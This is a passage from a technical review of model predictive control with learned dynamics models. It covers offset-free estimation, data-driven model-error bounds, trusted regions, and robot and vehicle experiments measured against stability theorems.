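Suppose the scalar plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + 0.05 and the model omits the constant. With u = −0.79x, the plant settles at 0.05/0.59 = 0.085. The offset-free controller applies u = −d̂ − 0.79x, where d̂ is its estimate of the disturbance. If each measurement corrects half of the remaining error in d̂, a plant that starts at 0 first rises to 0.05, because d̂ is still 0, and then falls below 0.001 by the ninth step.

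The method works even if the real error is not a constant. Suppose the loop has settled. The estimate d̂ has stopped changing, so the model's prediction must match the measurement, which gives x = 1.2x + u + d̂. Substituting u = −d̂ − 0.79x gives 0.59x = 0, and hence x = 0. This argument does not use the plant's own equation, so if the plant's input were 20 per cent weaker than in the model, the deviation would still vanish, with d̂ settling at 0.0625 instead of 0.05.

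For several variables, the simplest way to get this result is to use as many disturbances as measured outputs. Son and colleagues also list a rank condition, which ensures that the measurements can distinguish the disturbances from changes in the state. The argument assumes that the loop settles and that no constraint is active once it has. For example, if a heater cannot deliver enough power to hold the desired temperature, estimating the error cannot remove the deviation.

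Offset-free MPC also uses measurements to find the input that holds the plant at its target. Without it, an engineer would have to know this input to make a network exact at the target. Once the controller has found the input, the remaining error is zero at the resting point, so the earlier results for small proportional errors can apply around that point.

The method offers less protection before the error estimate converges. Son and colleagues explain that the controller can estimate an error only after it has affected a measurement, and that an estimate from one operating point may be wrong at another. Performance can therefore drop considerably when the desired output changes. A state limit close to the target still needs a margin until the estimate converges.

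One remedy is to record the final estimate of d each time the plant settles at a desired output. A general regression neural network, which averages recorded values and gives more weight to nearby ones, then predicts d for a new desired output. This map covers only steady states, so it needs far less data than learning the error at every state and input, which would amount to learning the whole plant. A conventional estimator corrects what the map misses during transitions or after the plant has changed. In simulations, the combined controller compensated for model error better than the standard version.

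Son and colleagues also use the learned map to analyse robust asymptotic stability. This analysis is difficult for the standard method because the estimator, the computation of the resting point and the MPC all influence one another.

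## Obtaining an error bound from data

All the guarantees require a bound on the model error before the controller starts, except that of offset-free MPC, which estimates a persistent error while the plant is running. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which trains a controller to tolerate a bounded error, calls its guarantee "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself". If the bound holds only with 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee also holds only with 95 per cent confidence. The paper leaves finding the bound to a separate identification step.

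Every method of obtaining an error bound from data must add an assumption, because finitely many measurements do not determine how the plant behaves where it was not measured.

| Method | Added assumption | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear least squares | the plant is linear, with noise independent over time | proportional, with a chosen probability |
| Samples and a Lipschitz constant | the slope of the error has a known limit | uniform |
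| Kernel interpolation | the plant is smooth, with a known limit on its complexity | uniform or proportional |
| Gaussian process | the same, plus a noise model | varies with the state, with a chosen probability |
| Conformal prediction | future data resemble the calibration data | holds for a chosen share of future data |

### Linear models

If the plant really is linear, only its coefficients are unknown. Take x⁺ = ax + u + noise, where a is unknown. Least squares gives an estimate â whose error is

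â − a = Σ xₖwₖ / Σ xₖ²,

where wₖ is the noise at step k. The terms in the numerator have either sign and partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n for n samples, while the denominator grows like n. The typical error is therefore σ_w/(σ_x√n), where σ_w and σ_x are the typical sizes of the noise and the state.

With noise of 0.1 and states around 1, the typical error in â is 0.01 after 100 samples and 0.001 after 10,000. This error, |a − â|, is also the model's proportional constant c. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the proof by Moldenhauer and colleagues holds for c up to 0.020 with one cost function and up to 0.0004 with another. If the designer allows for twice the typical error, meeting the first threshold takes 100 samples and meeting the second takes 250,000.

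For systems with several states and inputs, Schoellig and colleagues describe the result in two forms, either as separate bounds on the errors in A and B or as an ellipsoid that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability. They warn that the amount of data needed can be exponential in the worst case. Even in the scalar example, if the state stays around 0.01 instead of 1, the same accuracy requires 10,000 times as many samples. An identification experiment therefore has to excite the plant enough that its response is much larger than the noise.

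More data does not remove the error that comes from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear plant. If the plant has linear dynamics plus a term 0.5x², a linear model fitted to states spread evenly between −1 and 1 is wrong by 0.5 at both ends, however many samples are used. The ellipsoid does not account for this error.

### Why a low test error is not enough

A neural network with a low average test error can still be badly wrong in places, like the model with the narrow spike earlier. In higher dimensions, these places can be wide and still contain no test points. If the root mean square error is 0.01 over states spread evenly through a region, the model may still be wrong by 1 on 0.01 per cent of that region. In six dimensions, a cube of that volume spans about a fifth of the range of every variable. The cube could surround the target, and a test set of 1,000 points would probably include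 none from inside it.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers. Tests on known cases give no guarantee for other cases, and many networks change their output after perturbations that are too small to see and rarely occur by chance.

Testing a neural ODE also checks its error only at the sampled states and inputs. The test data are usually states at sampling times, not rates of change, so the natural check is to solve the equation over one control interval and compare the result with the next measurement.

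### Samples and Lipschitz constants

The earlier bound around a single training point, e + L_w d, extends to a whole region. If h is the largest distance from any state and input in the region to the nearest sample, the model error anywhere is at most

ε = (largest error at a sample) + L_w h, with L_w ≤ L_f + L_f̂.

The Lipschitz constants here cover changes in the input as well as the state. If the measurements are noisy, the first term must also include the largest possible noise. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the formula with a one-dimensional plant. The largest sampled error is 0.116, the largest gap is 0.363 and L_w is 0.192, so the error is at most 0.186 throughout the region.

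The sum L_f + L_f̂ can be far larger than L_w, because it covers the case where the plant and model slope in opposite directions. If the plant is 1.2x + u and the model is 1.19x + u, the sum is 3.1, while L_w is 0.01.

For short control intervals, part of this excess can be avoided by comparing changes in state instead of new states, since both plant and model barely move the state. For a differential equation with Lipschitz constant L, the change in state over an interval τ has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(Lτ) − 1. With L = 2 and τ = 0.1, the sum of the plant and model constants falls from 2.44 to 0.44, which is still large for a step of 0.1 time units.

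Knuth and colleagues avoid the sum by estimating L_w itself from data:

1. Draw many random pairs of samples and divide the difference in error by the distance between the two points.
2. Keep the largest of these slopes, and repeat with new batches of pairs.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the batch maxima. The estimate of L_w is this limit plus a margin for uncertainty in the fit.

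They choose the margin so that the estimate is high enough with probability 97.5 per cent. Their complete method needs three such estimates, and the probability that all three are high enough is about 93 per cent.

These probabilities are valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The method also assumes independent samples and a deterministic plant, since noise can give two nearby samples very different errors and make the slope between them arbitrarily large. A statistical test checks whether the fitted distribution is plausible, but passing does not prove that the distribution is right. If the error has a narrow spike that no sample hits, the measured slopes do not reflect it.

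### Verified constants for networks

The network's own constant, L_f̂, depends only on its weights, so software can bound it with certainty. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call the simplest bound, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, highly conservative. A small example shows why. For a ReLU network, the expression

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

always equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, and their product is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still compute x, but the product is 1,024.

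Tighter methods account for how the layers interact. They describe each activation function by its smallest and largest slope and solve a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. The standard version's computation time rises steeply with the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into one small problem per layer, so the time grows only in proportion to depth. Some older methods are much slower. One found no bound within ten minutes for a network with five layers of 40 neurons.

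Their method also uses the fact that the inputs lie in a limited region. If the input to a tanh neuron stays between 2 and 3, for example, its slope is at most about 0.07 instead of 1. The method computes such ranges layer by layer. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at its centre. Evaluating the Jacobian at sampled points takes less computation but gives no upper bound, because the slope may be larger between the points.

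A designer can also limit the network's Lipschitz constant in advance. Schoellig and colleagues describe spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix during training to limit its largest singular value. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Multiplying the network's output by a positive number then changes the limit from 1 to that number.

But all these methods analyze only the network, so a verified L_f̂ does not bound the model error without a value for L_f. Brau and colleagues note a similar limitation for classifiers, where a robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. The value of L_f has to come from knowledge of the plant, such as the greatest stiffness of a spring or the steepest rise of a reaction rate with temperature. No finite L_f exists if dry friction makes a force jump when the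 direction of motion changes.

### How much data a region needs

Suppose each variable ranges from −1 to 1 and the region is divided into cells with sides of 0.1. There are 20 cells along each axis and 20^d in total, where d is the total number of states and inputs. With one sample at the centre of each cell, the largest gap is half the cell's diagonal, 0.05√d. The table assumes L_w is at most 3.

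| Dimensions d | Cells with sides of 0.1 | Largest gap h | L_w h | Cells needed for L_w h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.071 | 0.21 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.087 | 0.26 | 140,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 13 million |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.12 | 0.37 | 160 billion |

The fourth column gives the part of the error bound that remains even if the model is perfect at every sample. Collecting 64 million samples at ten per second would take about 74 days, and the bound would still be 0.37.

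Lowering L_w is the most effective way to reduce the data requirement. Reducing it from 3 to 0.3 cuts the last entry from 160 billion to about 260,000, because eight cells per axis are then enough. A model whose slopes match the plant's therefore needs far fewer samples to certify, even if its average error is no lower.

Knuth and colleagues simulate a quadrotor with six states and six inputs, which they model as fully controllable. Nine million training samples spread over these 12 dimensions amount to fewer than four per axis. The method still gives an error bound of 0.134, because the estimate of L_w is only 0.216. Known physics helps keep the bound this low, since the network learns only how the inputs affect the state, and the data cover only small tilt angles. The bound is still loose, at more than half the largest distance the state moves in one step, which is about 0.25. In simulation,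 the quadrotor never strayed more than about 0.01 from its planned path.

### Kernel interpolation

A kernel model is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each sample. The weights make the model pass through every sample while keeping a measure of complexity, the norm, as small as possible. In *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models*, the error bound is

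|f(z) − f̂(z)| ≤ P(z) ‖f‖,

where z stands for the state and input together and ‖f‖ is the norm of the plant's dynamics. The function P depends only on the kernel and the positions of the samples. It is zero at each sample and grows with distance from the data.

Consider one variable, the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) and a single sample at the origin. Then

P(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²)) ≤ |x|.

One sample at the target thus already gives a proportional bound, with c = ‖f‖. More samples reduce P and lower this constant.

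The plant's norm ‖f‖ is unknown, so the designer assumes an upper limit on it. The fitted model has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the samples, so its norm cannot exceed ‖f‖. If the fitted model's norm is above the assumed limit, the limit is wrong, but a smaller norm does not confirm the limit, because ‖f‖ may still be above it.

Schimperna and colleagues prove how the error of kernel extended dynamic mode decomposition, the Koopman method from earlier sections, falls as the gap h shrinks. With the kernel in their simulations, the uniform bound falls as h^1.5, but the proportional constant falls only as h^0.5 because it depends on the error in the slope. Halving the gap lowers the uniform bound by a factor of 2.8 and the proportional constant by a factor of 1.4. Under this theorem, reducing the proportional constant tenfold requires a gap 100 times smaller, which means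 10,000 times as many sampled states when there are two state variables.

These rates require a smooth plant, with bounded derivatives up to third order for two states and fourth order for four. The model is linear in the input, so a grid over the states alone is enough, with a few different inputs at each grid point. That removes the inputs from the dimension count. However, the four-tank simulation still shows how slowly a grid becomes finer:

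| Grid points per axis | Spacing of the levels in two tanks | Samples | Time to compute one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 m | 15,650 | 0.37 s |
| 7 | 0.19 m | 60,050 | 1.88 s |

Almost four times as much data reduces the spacing by only a third and makes each plan take five times as long to compute. The longer computation is acceptable here because each control interval lasts 10 seconds.

The theorem would also be hard to apply to a real plant, because it assumes noise-free measurements very close to each grid point. They must be close because the fit amplifies any offset from the grid, and the amplification can increase as grid points move closer together. In the oscillator simulation with 352 points, the samples lie within 0.004 of a grid point, in a region 4 units wide. A simulator can start from any state, but a machine would have to come that close to each grid point 25 times.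 The theorem's constants also depend on the unknown plant, so it shows how fast the bound falls but not how large it is.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses the same kind of kernel but also allows for noise. Without noise, its standard deviation at z is the function P(z) above, so the kernel bound is a confidence band whose half-width is the plant's norm times the standard deviation. With noise, the factor multiplying the standard deviation must also account for the noise, and the band holds only with a chosen probability.

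Many controllers set the error bound at two standard deviations. Under the model's assumptions, this bound holds with about 95 per cent probability at any one state, but a stability proof requires it to hold at all states simultaneously. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the chance that all of them lay within their bounds would be about 36 per cent.

The band's accuracy also depends on the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that crosses unknown terrain with a height of 0.01 cos(18p) at position p. A model built from matching periodic functions predicts the terrain well even over a stretch with no measurements. A Gaussian process with tuned settings has a wider band there, as it should. With wrong settings, its prediction is biased and its band is too narrow.

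When MPC uses the terrain model, adding measurements from the missing stretch lets the car meet its speed limit at a lower control cost. But the time needed to fit a Gaussian process is proportional to the cube of the number of samples, so ten times as many samples take 1,000 times as long.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about smoothness and works with any model, including a neural network. It has three steps:

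1. Compute the model's error on n calibration samples that played no part in training.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a failure probability δ, take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest calibration error. If a new sample comes from the same source as the calibration samples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the bound with probability at least 95 per cent. Sorting the ratios |w|/(|x| + |u|) instead gives the constant for a bound proportional to |x| + |u|, with the same kind of guarantee.

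The guarantee is an average over all states in the data. The bound could always fail in a small part of the region, such as near the target, and still hold for 95 per cent of samples. A theorem that requires the bound to hold at every state therefore does not apply.

Long runs need more calibration data. To cover all 100 steps of a run with 95 per cent probability, one can set δ = 0.0005 for each step, which takes at least 1,999 calibration samples. Successive states in one run are not independent, so it is often simpler to calibrate with whole runs, taking the largest error in each of 99 independent runs and using the 95th smallest of these as the bound. This bound covers a new run of the same length under the same conditions with 95 per cent probability, but it does not cover an unlimited period of operation.

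### Making the model exact at the target

Subtracting f̂(0, 0) from a model makes it exact at a known resting point but doesn't change its slopes, so the proportionality constant in the error bound may still be large.

Suppose the plant has a fine ripple, as some electric motors do:

dx/dt = x + u + 0.05(cos(100x) − 1).

The plant rests at the origin without input. A linear model fitted to evenly spread data averages out the ripple and becomes x + u − 0.05, with an error of at most 0.05. Subtracting the offset gives x + u, which is exact at the origin, but raises the largest error to 0.10. The proportional constant is then 3.6, far above this plant's limit of 0.414. Under the feedback u = −2.414x, a state that starts at −0.5 stops at about −0.045, short of the target.

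The slope of the error near the target therefore needs its own bound. If that slope is at most s at the origin and the second derivative of the error is at most H, then within distance r

c ≤ s + ½Hr.

With s = 0.02, H = 1 and r = 0.2, this gives c ≤ 0.12. A designer can measure the plant's slopes near the target and build them into the model, so that the network learns only the remaining curvature. Noise makes the slope estimate less accurate when the measurements are close together. If each measurement has an error of up to 0.001, then, ignoring curvature, two measurements at x = ±0.1 determine the slope to within 0.01, but two at ±0.01 determine it only to within 0.1.

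Schimperna and colleagues place one grid point at the target and fix the model's value there before fitting the rest, so that the error at the target is zero. They then bound the error away from the target using the largest difference between the Jacobians of plant and model. In their theorem, this difference becomes small as the grid points get closer together and the measurements get closer to the grid points. For a Gaussian process, a noise-free data point at the target has a similar effect, because it shrinks the width of the confidence band to zero there.

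### When the controller changes the data

Each of these bounds applies to a particular region or source of data, and the controller can take the plant elsewhere. In the running example, the first plan from x = 1 starts with u = −2.36. If the training data contain only inputs between −1 and 1, the controller's first input is already outside that range.

The optimiser also tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose that 100 different plans would all cost 10 on the plant, and that the predicted costs have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimiser chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is about 7.5 on average, or 2.5 standard deviations below the true cost. A random test set does not reproduce this selection.

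A conformal bound is not valid for a controller if its calibration data came from a different one. To get a valid bound, the engineer can keep the model and controller fixed, collect new runs, and calibrate on those. The bound then applies to further runs from similar starting points. However, if the engineer uses the new data to refit the model, or the new bound to adjust the limits on the controller's plans, the controller behaves differently and the calibration no longer applies.

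Another approach is to keep the plant where the bound holds. Knuth and colleagues define a trusted region as all states and inputs within distance r of a training sample. Their planner keeps each planned point at least ε inside the boundary, where ε is the error bound for the region. The plant ends up within ε of the planned state and therefore stays inside the region, so the bound also holds for the next step. Feedback corrects the deviation at each step so that it doesn't accumulate.

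The margin can be narrow. For example, if the largest sampled error is 0.05, L_w = 0.5 and r = 0.15, then ε is at most 0.125, and a plan must stay within 0.025 of a sample. The method needs L_w < 1 because otherwise increasing r would increase the error bound by at least as much.

In simulation, Knuth and colleagues compare this planner with one that ignores the trusted region. The table gives the largest distance between the plant and its planned trajectory in each run, averaged over many runs with feedback.

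| Simulated system | Plans inside the trusted region | Unrestricted plans |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state system | 0.099 | 8.7 |
| Quadrotor | 0.003 | 10.6 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 0.010 | 0.090 |

On the quadrotor, feedback made the unrestricted plans worse. The average without feedback was 4.3. The feedback uses the learned model to compute each correction, and those corrections were wrong outside the region the data covered. Restricting the plans to the trusted region was not enough without feedback. In the two-state system, the plant drifted out of the region and diverged, missing the plans by 12.8 on average.

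In these tests, the planner computes each path once, and a separate feedback law follows it. The tests therefore support staying near the data, but they do not measure how far an MPC that replans at every step would drift. The guarantee also requires at least as many inputs as states. A robot arm with direct control of its joint speeds meets this condition, but a car does not.

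## Experiments on robots, vehicles and process plants

Most experiments with MPC and learned models measure how closely a robot follows a path, but they rarely measure how much model error the loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, which is what the theorems predict.

Engineers have run MPC with learned dynamics on hardware for more than a decade. Bouffard and colleagues flew a quadrotor with learning-based MPC computed on board in 2012. Hewing and colleagues applied Gaussian-process models to miniature race cars in 2018, and Carron and colleagues used data-driven MPC on a robot arm in 2019. Torrente and colleagues used Gaussian processes for quadrotors in 2021, and Salzmann and colleagues used neural networks for them in 2023. In *Feedback Favors the Generalization of Neural ODEs*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) credit this later work with showing that a learned component can improve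 on physics alone. They also note that these models learned from a fixed environment, so control gets worse when conditions change. Several newer experiments therefore correct the model while the robot is running.

### Simulated plants

A simulation can test robustness to model error only if the simulated plant differs from the controller's model. In the slug-flow study, *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control*, the same neural ODE serves as both. The controller plans 40 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead and applies a smoothed version of the first input. The outflow reaches its set point after 15 to 18 seconds of a 30-second run, with no second controller for comparison. Because the simulation has no model error, the result shows that the optimiser can control the neural ODE but doesn't establish that it could control a real pipeline.

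The network also learned from a simplified physical model that leaves out pressure losses, not from a real pipe. Such models can be far off, and the paper cites laboratory measurements showing that an established flow simulator predicted about twice the real outflow. It lists validation against laboratory and field data as a next step.

Jia and colleagues did introduce large errors. Their paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, adds a neural ODE to a physical model of a quadrotor to capture air drag. The network learned from 40 trajectories of 200 points each. During operation, a feedback term corrects the model. The controller runs an estimate x̂ of the state alongside the measured state x:

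dx̂/dt = f̂(x, u) + 3(x − x̂).

It then predicts using the right-hand side, including the correction. If the model error w is constant, the gap x − x̂ settles at w/3, at which point the correction equals w and cancels the error. Offset-free MPC removes a persistent error in a similar way.

The test combined several errors. The quadrotor's mass differed from the model by 37.6 per cent, its inertia about two axes by 40 per cent and its drag coefficients by 14 to 25 per cent, and a disturbance of 0.3 newtons acted along each axis. The controller planned 10 steps ahead and had to follow a looping path that was not in the training data. Jia and colleagues compared six models:

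- The neural ODE with feedback had the lowest tracking error.
- The neural ODE without feedback did better than physics alone but still had considerable errors.
- An ordinary network trained on single steps did worse than the neural ODE, which Jia and colleagues attribute to poor predictions over several steps.
- The other three were physics alone, physics with feedback, and a network that adapted its last layer during flight.

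Jia and colleagues call these flight tests, but the tests appear to be simulations, because they model drag with a formula with fitted coefficients and apply parameter errors as percentages.

Their theorem covers the state estimate, not the closed loop. If the model error is at most ε, the gap x − x̂ eventually falls to ε/3 or less, and the corrected model is wrong by at most 2ε. That is twice the bound for the uncorrected model, so the theorem does not guarantee that the correction improves the predicted rate of change. The correction helps when the error changes slowly compared with the feedback, which takes about a third of a second to respond here. It therefore suits a constant mass error or steady wind better than a gust.

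*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) also uses simulation, testing a controller that learns the error in its model by least squares as a four-legged robot walks. The tests run in two physics simulators, so the simulated robot's dynamics at least differ from the controller's model.

### When the more accurate model controls worse

Walking robots are hard to model because the forces jump whenever a foot touches the ground. Moore, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, found that the one-step errors of their model of a four-legged robot fit a Cauchy distribution better than a normal one. In an exact Cauchy distribution, about one error in 157 is more than 100 times the median error. A uniform error bound has to cover these rare large errors, so it would be far larger than the error at a typical step.

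Moore and colleagues compared standard networks with networks whose Lipschitz constant they limited during training. In the controlled tests reported below, the controller estimated the robot's state. Each run lasted 11 seconds and counted as a success if neither the body nor the hips touched the ground.

| Network | One-step test error | Sideways trot to the left, 1 m/s | Gallop, 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
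| Standard, fully trained | 0.476 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Standard, training stopped early | 0.545 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Smooth | 0.571 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The network with the lowest test error failed every time. Stopping its training early helped when the robot trotted to the left, but it still failed all five runs to the right, whereas the smooth network succeeded in all five. In another comparison, a large network that had not yet met its smoothness limit had the lowest multi-step prediction error, 0.75, but a control cost of 89.5. A smooth network of the same size had an error of 0.87 and a control cost of 11.8.

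One explanation is that the optimiser follows the network's derivatives, and the standard network's were noisy. But smoothness also helped a second optimiser, which tries many random plans instead of using derivatives. Its success rate on the trot to the left rose from none of five to five of five. The smooth network probably also has fewer false dips in predicted cost for an optimiser to exploit. The test error did not reflect this difference because the test data came from random inputs.

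These results support smoothness as a design goal, but they don't make the stability proofs much easier to apply in practice. The limit on the Lipschitz constant was 10,000, and tighter limits slowed learning. Moore and colleagues stress that this limit may be far above the network's true constant. But even if the constant for one time step were only 100, the factor L^N in the proofs would reach 10²⁰ over ten steps.

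### Laboratory hardware

In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) trained a network entirely in simulation and used it to fly a real quadrotor. The controller plans half a second (50 steps) ahead and replans 100 times a second on the drone's own computer. In simulation, the predicted position was off by 0.06 metres on average over that horizon. For the flights, they attached a 0.35-kilogram payload, which raised the drone's mass by 35 per cent.

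The drone stayed below its set height of 1 metre when the network was fixed, but reached it in about 7 seconds with adaptation. The adaptation is fast enough to run on board because it changes only 100 numbers, equal to about 1 per cent of the number of weights in the network. With adaptation, the typical position error fell from 0.136 to 0.107 metres on a figure-of-eight path and from 0.134 to 0.099 metres on a circle.

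A simplified calculation suggests why the drone flew too low but did not become unstable. Let h be the height error in metres, and suppose a controller designed for a mass of 1 kilogram sets the thrust to 9.81 − 20h − 9(dh/dt) newtons. With a mass of 1.35 kilograms, the height follows

1.35 d²h/dt² + 9 dh/dt + 20h = −3.43.

The right-hand side is the extra weight in newtons. The equation describes a mass on a damped spring, which is stable for any mass. The payload makes the drone settle 0.17 metres too low. A heavier payload would lower it further, but no payload within the motors' capacity makes this idealised loop unstable. A large mass error can therefore be much less dangerous than an equally large error elsewhere in the model.

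The experiment also does not test the predictive controller alone. Altawaitan and Atanasov added incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion for robustness, a second control method that computes changes to the motor commands from measured accelerations. They present no stability theorem for the combined system.

In *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026), the controller of a miniature race car uses a Gaussian process to learn a correction to its physical model. It plans 40 steps, or 1.3 seconds, ahead and replans 30 times a second. After the first 15 seconds, the researchers shifted the neutral steering position back and forth by up to 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees. The nominal controller, which used only the physical model, weaved along the straights and broke its safety margin in some corners, and its lap times got worse. The learning controller's lap times stayed largely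 the same.

The steering test also shows how computation limits learning on hardware. Each control step had to finish within 30 milliseconds, so the researchers restricted the exact Gaussian process to the latest 400 measurements. Their new approximation keeps information from all the data with a constant amount of computation per step. The two versions raced about equally well on the track, so recent measurements were evidently enough for this disturbance.

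The race car does not fit the stability theorems. To save time, its optimiser solves a single quadratic approximation of the planning problem at each step, but the proofs for nonlinear models generally assume an optimal plan. The cost function also rewards progress around the track, so the car has no resting point to settle at. The paper leaves closed-loop guarantees to future work.

Moving from simulation to hardware usually adds error. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) trained Gaussian processes in simulation and used them on a small Crazyflie quadrotor at 50 Hz. The drone respected its constraint, but every controller tracked its path less accurately than in simulation, including those that used the simulator's own equations. The paper attributes this to model error, noise in the state estimate and training only on simulated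 data, and suggests offset-free MPC to reduce the steady-state error.

On legged robots, the reported gains are mostly in accuracy, speed or versatility:

- In *Thruster-Enhanced Locomotion* (2025), a walking robot with thrusters uses a learned correction for the forces at its feet. On hardware, the corrected model had lower errors in roll, pitch and yaw than the uncorrected one. It also gave steadier roll and needed less thrust during a trot.
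- Kotecha, Shirwatkar and Kolathaya (2026), in *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds*, build the equations of mechanics into the network. This made planning up to four times as efficient, and they tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.
- Moore and colleagues transferred their smooth networks to a real robot without further training. It regained its footing after a fall on a slippery slope covered in debris.

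### Predicted and observed limits

To test a stability theorem directly, an experimenter would increase the model error in steps until the loop became unstable, then compare the error at that point with the predicted limit. Neither the drone nor the race-car experiment did this. Altawaitan and Atanasov tested their drone with a single payload, and the race-car experiment used a single range of steering offsets.

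The clearest comparison between a theorem's requirements and test results concerns the number of sampled plans, not the model error. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) analyses a controller that draws random input sequences at each step and averages them, giving more weight to those with a lower cost. With too few samples, the average can be a poor input. For a simulated linear plant, the theorem guarantees stability with at least 153 samples per step, but 30 were enough in the tests.

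The gap is larger for the speed of convergence. The theorem guarantees that each step reduces the deviation to at most 0.943 times its previous value, while the optimal linear feedback reduces it to 0.362 times. Halving the deviation therefore takes about 12 steps at the guaranteed rate and less than one with the optimal feedback. The paper describes its threshold as sufficient but not sharp. The theoretical examples in earlier sections had even larger gaps for model error, with limits 16 to more than 500 times too strict.

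Jia and colleagues deliberately varied the model error, but they tested only prediction. They changed the parameters of a spiral-shaped motion and tried feedback gains from 0 to 45. The prediction error grew with the parameter error. Raising the gain reduced the prediction error at first, but then increased it because the feedback also amplifies measurement noise. With a gain of 45, a measurement error of 0.01 changes the predicted rate by 0.45. In a separate test, the state estimate stayed well within the theoretical bound, which they call relatively conservative.

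### From trials to sustained operation

Laboratory trials last for a limited number of laps, flights or walks, whereas an industrial controller may have to run for months as equipment wears and sensors drift. The slug-flow paper cites one industrial example, a 2019 report by Diehl and colleagues that an ultra-deepwater Petrobras well produced 10 per cent more oil after a field application of advanced control. MPC supervised the conventional feedback controllers that regulated the well. This is evidence that MPC can work on a real, unstable flow. The slug-flow paper does not present it as a test of learned dynamics, so it is weak evidence on whether a neural ODE could do the same job.

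The October 2026 review by Schoellig and colleagues describes applications in healthcare, robotics, energy and industrial processes, including the gradual reduction of a patient's medication. Its overview does not report how long the controllers ran or how often they failed. In a related technique, a network imitates the decisions of an MPC to save computing time, replacing the optimiser but not the model of the plant. The review finds only a few hardware applications of this technique, including power electronics, robots and production-grade control units for cars.

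Schoellig and colleagues write that performance on real systems depends strongly on how well the training data cover the conditions of use. Randomising the simulator during training compensates for part of the mismatch between training and use, but it is hard to predict how much this will reduce performance. They call for benchmarks that reflect what deployment requires, including robustness, safety and computing time as well as task performance. Only 38 of the 182 conference papers they reviewed (20.9 per cent) released their code, which makes the rest harder for outsiders to check.

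### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a failure. With 95 per cent confidence, its probability of failure under the same conditions is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 45 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. The five successes of Moore's smooth network therefore leave its reliability largely uncertain. They are much stronger evidence that it is better than the standard network, which failed all five of its runs on the same task. If the choice of network made no difference, five successes in these ten runs would all come from the same network less than 1 per cent of the time.

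Stability also concerns what happens after the test ends. The reactor with cooling at 40 per cent of its modelled strength is unstable, but its deviation doubles only every 20 time units. If one time unit is a second, a deviation of 0.01 would grow to only 0.015 in an 11-second run, a change that measurement noise could easily hide.

Successful runs also cover only the starting points the experimenter tried. The earlier plant dx/dt = x + u + 0.5x², for example, would pass a thousand tests from starts between −1 and 1, yet it diverges from a start at 3, which rules out stability over any region that includes 3. No finite number of successful runs can prove stability over a whole region without further assumptions about the plant.

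Trials are more informative if the experimenter disturbs the plant and measures how fast it recovers. With only 70 per cent of its modelled cooling, the reactor takes about twice as long to halve a deviation as it would with an exact model. It would still pass a test that checks only whether the temperature returns to its target, but its slower recovery would reveal the model error.

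## When a stability guarantee can be relied on

A theorem can prove stability over a whole region, which a series of successful runs cannot do. If the proof is correct, the guarantee holds for any machine that satisfies the theorem's conditions. Theorems for MPC with a learned model usually have six conditions.

| Condition | How to check it | Example of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
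| The error bound holds throughout a region | Compute it from data and a justified limit on the error's slope | A narrow spike between test points stops the reactor at x = 0.301 | More data, a smoother model, or a monitor |
| The state stays in that region | Find the largest set V(x) ≤ constant inside it | A disturbance pushes the plant dx/dt = x + u + 0.5x² beyond 2.83 | Tighter limits or a fallback controller |
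| The designer knows the constants, and they leave a positive margin | Compute them for the actual model and cost | A Lipschitz constant set to 0.995 is really at least 1.55 | Verified upper bounds |
| The optimiser finds a good enough plan in time | Record the cost and computing time of each plan | The solver stops early with a plan worse than the old one | Keep the old plan and patch its end |
| The controller knows the state | Compare the estimate with an independent sensor | A sensor drifts | A second sensor, or a model built from inputs and outputs |
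| The plant does not change | Repeat the identification experiment | Deposits weaken the reactor's cooling | Refit the model or adapt it online |

A machine that fails one of these conditions may still be stable, but the theorem no longer proves it. If an engineer establishes each of the six conditions with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all six hold may be as low as 70 per cent, because the uncertainties add up.

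### Existence results and certificates

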